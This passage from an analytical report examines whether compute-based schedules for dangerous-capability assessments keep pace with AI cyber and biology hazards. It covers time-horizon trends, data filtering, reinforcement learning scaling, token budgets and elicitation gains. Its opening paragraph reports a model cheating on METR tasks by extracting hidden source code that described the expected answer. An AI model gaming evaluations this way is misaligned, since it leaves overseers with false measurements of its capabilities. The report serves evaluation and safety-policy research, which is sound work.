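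Cheating now also makes the leading models hard for METR to measure. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts. A scoring decision could therefore move the next point on the chart a long way, with no change in the model.

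If effective compute grows 9x a year, each doubling time implies a certain gain per 4x increase:

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in horizon per 4x |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, November 2025 estimate | 8 months | 1.9x |
| Software, 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 2.1x |
| Cyber, five sets of tasks | About 5 months | 2.9x |
| Cyber, February 2026 estimate | 4.7 months | 3.1x |
| Software, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 3.5x |

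The difference between 2x and 3.5x matters a lot for scheduling. If the failure rate is constant, doubling a model's horizon can raise its success rate on a task by at most 25 percentage points. Growing the horizon 3.5x can raise it by up to 43 points, for example from 17% to 61% within one interval.

But the table assumes that effective compute grew at a constant rate. A faster trend could mean that each 4x increase now brings a larger gain, or that developers complete each 4x increase sooner and get the same gain as before. A chart of results by release date would look the same in both cases.

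### Time horizons against training compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, provide a rare estimate based on compute. They used the open Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, because each family contains several sizes trained by almost the same method. They tested whether the time horizon follows this law:

log Y = α + γ(log A + log C)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the factor by which better algorithms multiply that compute, so A × C is effective compute. The constant α sets the starting level. The schedule depends on the constant γ, because a 4x increase in effective compute multiplies the horizon by 4^γ.

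A is fixed within a family, so the formula predicts a straight line when horizon and compute are both on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues fitted a single slope to 30 data points, allowing a different starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope accounted for 90.6% of the remaining variation, over a range of compute spanning between six and seven fourfold increases. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had less text per parameter. When the researchers corrected for this with Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the share rose to 94.9%.

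Their other estimates imply a value for γ. The time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3x a year, and OpenAI's total research compute grew at nearly the same rate. Whitfill and colleagues put algorithmic progress at about 3.5x a year. If training compute kept pace with research compute, effective compute grew about 11.5x a year, which makes γ about 0.49. A 4x increase in effective compute would roughly double the time horizon. For a task made of chained steps, this means the error rate per step halves with each 4x increase, the faster of the two scenarios in the earlier calculation for a 100-step task.

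This is encouraging for a compute-indexed schedule, since a doubling is a limited and fairly regular gain, but the evidence is thin. The researchers inferred the Qwen models' horizons from ordinary benchmark scores, which are already known to rise with compute, and this accounts for part of the good fit. They measured the Llama models' horizons directly, but less carefully than METR usually does. They describe the results as broadly consistent with their theory but not decisive.

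Both families also predate the recent acceleration and received less training for long agentic tasks than leading models do now. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* suggests that this kind of training may use compute more efficiently than pretraining as tasks get longer. If it does, γ is larger for current models than for the ones Whitfill and colleagues studied. In their projections, Whitfill and colleagues assume a constant γ and leave out the possibility that AI systems greatly speed up research on algorithms. Using those assumptions and OpenAI's plans for its computing budget, they expected a model to succeed at month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029.

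An error in γ causes an error in the safety buffer. Suppose effective compute grows 9x a year, and that in November 2025 a developer accepted the eight-month doubling time and wanted a 6x buffer for cyberattacks. It would choose practice tasks a little under half as long as the attack it feared. If the true doubling time was 4.7 months, a model would get from the practice tasks to the attack with only 2.9x more effective compute. If assessments were spaced 4x apart in effective compute, a model could pass through the whole buffer between two of them.

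If faster growth in effective compute caused the acceleration instead, the buffer would still be 6x. The developer would reach the 4x trigger sooner, after about four and a half months, provided that its measure of effective compute picked up the change. A developer who can't tell which explanation is right needs a time limit as well as the compute trigger. Under the first explanation, the model would cross the buffer in a little under six months. Assessments every three months would include one before that point, but an assessment every six months could come about a week too late.

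## Changing hazardous performance without more pretraining compute

Successive frontier models differ in compute, data and post-training, so comparing their scores can't show which of these made them more dangerous. A cleaner test keeps pretraining compute about the same and changes something else. Compute is a dependable guide to hazardous performance if that performance hardly changes in such a test. If it changes a lot, compute is a good guide only while developers keep everything else the same.

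### Filtering biology out of the training text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch with the same 6.9-billion-parameter design on 550 billion tokens each, so each run took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations. One model used unfiltered text. For another, the researchers removed every document with two or more terms from a list drawn from dual-use biology (research that could help with both medicine and weapons). The filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. The researchers repeated a little of the remaining text to keep the amount of training equal.

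O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the biology questions in WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge that Ren and colleagues compared with training compute. The unfiltered model scored about 50%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%, a known flaw in the questions. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also tested the models without showing them a list of options, as Bhagia and colleagues did with MMLU. In that format, the filtered models did no better than guessing. Filtering did not lower their scores on everyday reasoning, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

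So two models with the same training compute and about the same general ability can differ completely in what they know about a dangerous subject. Ren and colleagues found a close correlation between training compute and hazardous biology knowledge, probably because most developers train on similar web text. Models trained with more compute then learn more of everything in that text, including the dangerous parts.

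The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. The filtered models were still resistant after about 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subjects, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one such safeguard but had no effect on the filtered models.

Still, the 305 million tokens O'Brien and colleagues used are only about 0.06% of the original training. Anthropic's 2023 rule on extra training allowed up to 1%, which here would be 5.5 billion tokens, or 18 times as many. A filtered model might fail a test that used that much extra training.

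Adding information to the prompt can also restore the ability without any training. In tests, the filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A developer that gives such a model a search tool could bring back much of what the filter removed, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool wouldn't need the model as much.

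Filtering makes a model safer than one would predict from its compute. That prediction error is harmless for the filtered model but can be dangerous when the developer trains the next one. Suppose a developer assesses a filtered model, finds no hazardous knowledge, and then trains a successor on unfiltered text with 1.5x the compute. None of the published intervals would require a new assessment, even though the successor could have a great deal of hazardous knowledge that the first model lacked.

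### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI ran a similar comparison on a much larger model in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as the company's earlier model, Kimi K3, with much more compute spent on post-training. Most of the added post-training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to favor the approaches that scored well.

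In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) summarizes Moonshot's report that the model's hacking ability rose steadily as post-training grew. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general data for mid-training (a stage between pretraining and post-training) and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning mix. Because anyone can download and modify the finished model, Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It also tested a version trained with both left in.

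In the test, a model tries to write working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. It receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to run code of its choosing on the target. The K3 score comes from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The last column is calculated assuming that attempts are independent and that every model had three.

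| Model | Tasks solved | Implied success in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 13% |
| K3.1 Pro with security data | 90.5% | 54% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 43% |

The two versions of K3.1 Pro show that data affects a hazardous skill even when almost everything else stays the same. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. The 9.5-point drop in its score looks small partly because the score was already near its maximum.

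The comparison between K3 and the released model is more informative about compute. Their pretraining was the same, and Moonshot had tried to remove security material from the later stages, but the score still rose by 48 points. Removing the data cancelled only a sixth of the total gain, or a little over a quarter when measured by single attempts. Most of the improvement seems to come from practice at ordinary programming, combined with K3's existing knowledge of security. The filter may also have missed some security material.

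Filtering worked much better for O'Brien and colleagues, and there are at least two possible reasons. A model can't easily work out facts about particular viruses from text on other subjects, whereas writing an exploit relies on skills that any good programmer has. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered from the start of pretraining, while Moonshot intervened after pretraining K3. Nobody can say how much each reason matters without a model that has both a filtered pretraining corpus and heavy training in programming.

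### Counting reinforcement learning as compute

K3.1 Pro did use more training compute than K3, so a rule that counts every operation might have required an assessment. That depends on how much compute post-training used relative to pretraining, which Moonshot has not published. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) notes that an earlier model, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

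At that proportion, a developer could change its reinforcement learning a great deal without moving the total much:

| Growth in reinforcement learning compute | Growth in total training compute |
|---|---|
| 4x | 1.11x |
| 10x | 1.33x |
| 84x | 4x |

OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for its o3 model as for o1. If o1 had used the same proportion of reinforcement learning compute as R1-Zero, this increase would have raised total compute by only about a third.

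Khatri and colleagues looked for a scaling law for this stage of training. They hold the starting model and the training problems fixed and fit an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves after reinforcement learning with compute C, and R₀ is the share it solves at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

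Under the formula, a 4x increase in reinforcement learning compute can deliver at most a third of the total possible gain if B is 1, and at most 60% if B is 2. A model with R1-Zero's split between pretraining and reinforcement learning compute could achieve that third of the possible gain while its total training compute grew by 11%.

Khatri and colleagues tested the curve by training a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They fitted the curve to results from the first 50,000 hours of chip time, leaving out about the first 1,500, and extended it to 100,000 hours. The later results closely followed the forecast. For a larger model, they fitted the first 16,000 hours and forecast up to 45,000. These forecasts cover factors of 2 and 2.8, both less than one 4x interval, and each continues a run that was already under way.

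The ceiling also depends on the recipe. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, and some other recipes became unstable when run for longer. A developer that improves its recipe therefore has to fit a new curve, which requires a fairly long run.

The main objection to applying the curve to dangerous capabilities is that it predicts success at the kind of task the model is trained on. The researchers measured it on 1,000 problems held out from the training collection. They also saw steady gains on AIME, a mathematics competition that was not part of the training data, but this is still mathematics. The curve does not show how fast the same training improves a model's ability to write an exploit or a laboratory plan.

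Forecasts seem to be less reliable outside mathematics. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler law, in which the score rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. The simpler law is often sufficient because most training runs stop before the curve flattens. Both fitted existing results almost perfectly. Their forecasts at twice the compute were reliable for mathematics and average scores, but varied more for coding and planning, which are closer to hacking. The paper attributes this variation to noise in training.

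Moonshot's account is some evidence that a hazardous skill can improve smoothly during this stage. The company says it reworked its training so that each increment of reinforcement learning compute gives "stable, predictable returns", and hacking ability rose steadily too. But it published only the scores in the table above. If it released its intermediate scores and the compute used to reach each one, researchers could fit a curve to the early scores and check it against the later ones.

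### Success rises with the token budget

A model's performance can change without further training. An agent working on a task uses tokens to write out its reasoning, run commands and read the results. Testers have to limit how many tokens it can use, and its score depends on that limit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much the limit affects scores on hacking tasks.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success on its narrow cyber tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. As an example, it describes a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling. About 8% of the tasks were solvable only with more than 10 million tokens. Even with a limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost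 only about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

Older models gained much less from a larger budget because they soon lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes. In a later study, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the institute estimated how the budget changes a model's time horizon at 80% success:

| Model | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
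|---|---|---|
| One recent frontier model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| The current frontier | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

To get the sevenfold increase at the frontier from training instead, a developer would need about 11x more effective compute if each 4x increase in compute multiplies the horizon by 3.1, as the institute's February trend roughly implies. If each 4x increase only doubles the horizon, as Whitfill and colleagues' estimate suggests, the developer would need about 50x. Both figures are larger than Anthropic's original 6x buffer. The conversion is rough, but it means that an attacker with a large token budget could get performance well past a threshold that testers with a small budget believed was still some way off.

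Using the same token budget for every model only partly solves the problem, because newer models gain more from extra tokens and a small budget hides some of the progress between generations. For models from the past year, the institute's trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. At the steeper rate, a capability that appeared to double every five months would double about every three.

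Larger token budgets help more in some fields than in others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to twelve models with large budgets on seven benchmarks. Scores in cybersecurity, mathematics and software kept improving well beyond the usual limits, but on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work. An intruder usually knows whether an exploit has worked, and in the cyber tests the models were told when they had succeeded. A model giving advice on a biology experiment can't run it to see the result, so a larger budget may help less.

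### Whether the token curve is predictable

Testers can use the logarithmic rule to forecast success at larger token budgets. If success rises by the same amount from 2.5 to 5 million tokens as from 5 to 10 million, they can expect two more doublings, to 40 million, to add about twice that amount. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance on simulated networks also rose linearly with the logarithm of the token budget and did not level off.

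Performance gains from larger token budgets may eventually slow. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tests four agent systems on four benchmarks outside cybersecurity, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Every system kept improving as its budget grew. At small budgets, some improved faster than they would have by making independent attempts and keeping the best, but at the largest budgets all of them improved more slowly than that on average. A tester who extended a line from the middle of the range would have overestimated performance at the largest budgets, which is a safer error than underestimating it.

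Averages are also easier to forecast than the moment when a model first completes a particular long attack. No model finished AISI's 32-step network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded no completed attacks, however many smaller budgets they tried, but could still have learned something from the number of steps completed.

Another approach is to estimate how many tokens a task requires. Across AISI's cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, the smallest number of tokens any agent used to succeed rose as a power law of the time a skilled human would need, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. Testers could use this trend to avoid setting too small a token budget for long tasks, although individual tasks vary widely around it.

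AISI still treats forecasting the results of runs with large token budgets from runs with small ones as an open problem. A curve fitted to one model may not hold for its successor, because newer models use tokens differently. Newer models do better on average, but they do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. So a developer can forecast how its current model will perform with more tokens better than it can forecast how its next model will.

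### Elicitation gains measured in compute

Techniques other than using more tokens can also improve a trained model. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) measured the benefit of several techniques as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. The techniques they reviewed included tools, better prompting and choosing among several answers. Most had gains of more than 5x, and some more than 20x. One such technique, discovered just after an assessment, could use up most or all of a 6x buffer.

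More recent figures are of a similar size. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, puts the gain from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, at 10x on three science and mathematics tests. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,000 tokens, while models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million, or about 14 times as many. The post says that a tenfold reduction in training compute requires 1.4 orders of magnitude (25 times) more tokens, but its token counts imply about 1.2 orders of magnitude. At the lower rate, using five times as many tokens would replace a 4x increase in training compute.

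None of these measurements comes from a hazardous task. The token results for cyber tasks suggest that gains on hazardous tasks could be at least as large, but those results cover only one kind of elicitation in one field.

Ruiloba Portilla also found evidence for compute rules. At any given token budget, models with more training compute scored higher, and extra tokens brought diminishing returns in every period studied. Training compute also affects how much a model gains from extra tokens. Of two open models that OpenAI released together, the one with nine times more training compute gained about five times as much per extra token on a scientific programming test. So elicitation can move a model past a threshold early, but it probably can't substitute for training indefinitely.

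### Whether effective compute absorbs these gains

Defenders of compute-indexed schedules can answer most of this evidence by pointing out that effective compute is meant to include improvements in method. If better post-training improves performance as much as a 5x increase in compute would, the developer should record a 5x increase and run a new assessment, even if it used hardly any more chips.

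This reply works well when a new method improves everything together, because the developer's measure, whether loss or an average of test scores, then improves as the hazard grows. It fails when a change affects one hazard much more than the rest. The models in this section show how this can happen.

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models are the clearest case. They would have about the same effective compute on any index built from their scores on general knowledge, everyday reasoning and reading, but the filtered model scored no better than chance on one test of hazardous biology.

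Kimi K3, a leading model, shows a similar mismatch. It came close to the best American models on popular benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, but was far behind them in hacking. British and American government testers gave it an overall score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, as Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. On AISI's 32-step network attack, it reached step 17 on average, while the American models with the strongest cyber skills reached step 28.5, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

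An index of popular benchmarks would therefore have overstated K3's cyber risk. That sounds harmless, but it also left room for K3's successor to catch up in hacking without improving nearly as much in general. Moonshot's own scores suggest that something like this happened:

| Test | Kimi K3 | K3.1 Pro as released | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long programming tasks | 56.0% | 61.2% | 5 points |
| Writing exploits | 33.3% | 81.0% | 48 points |

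The two gains are not strictly comparable, because a point may be harder to earn on one test than the other. Other general scores may also have risen by more than five points. But a developer that relied on the programming test to measure effective compute could easily have judged the update to be modest.

A larger token budget raises a model's success at hacking without changing the model, so its loss on a fixed text stays the same. An index based on agents' test scores can reflect the gain, but only if the testers use budgets as large as an attacker would.

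The obvious fix is to measure effective compute separately for each hazard, which Ruan and colleagues' method would allow. For hacking, a developer could run a few dozen exploit exercises throughout training and convert the scores into the compute its old recipe would have needed to match them. This would have caught the improvement in K3.1 Pro, since Moonshot noticed it by testing hacking ability as it increased post-training.

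But a developer that does this is using frequent, cheap tests of the hazard, rather than compute, to decide when to run expensive ones. Converting to compute adds little unless the old recipe's curve for exploit exercises is smooth and well measured. That requires a scaling law for a hazardous task, which developers still lack.
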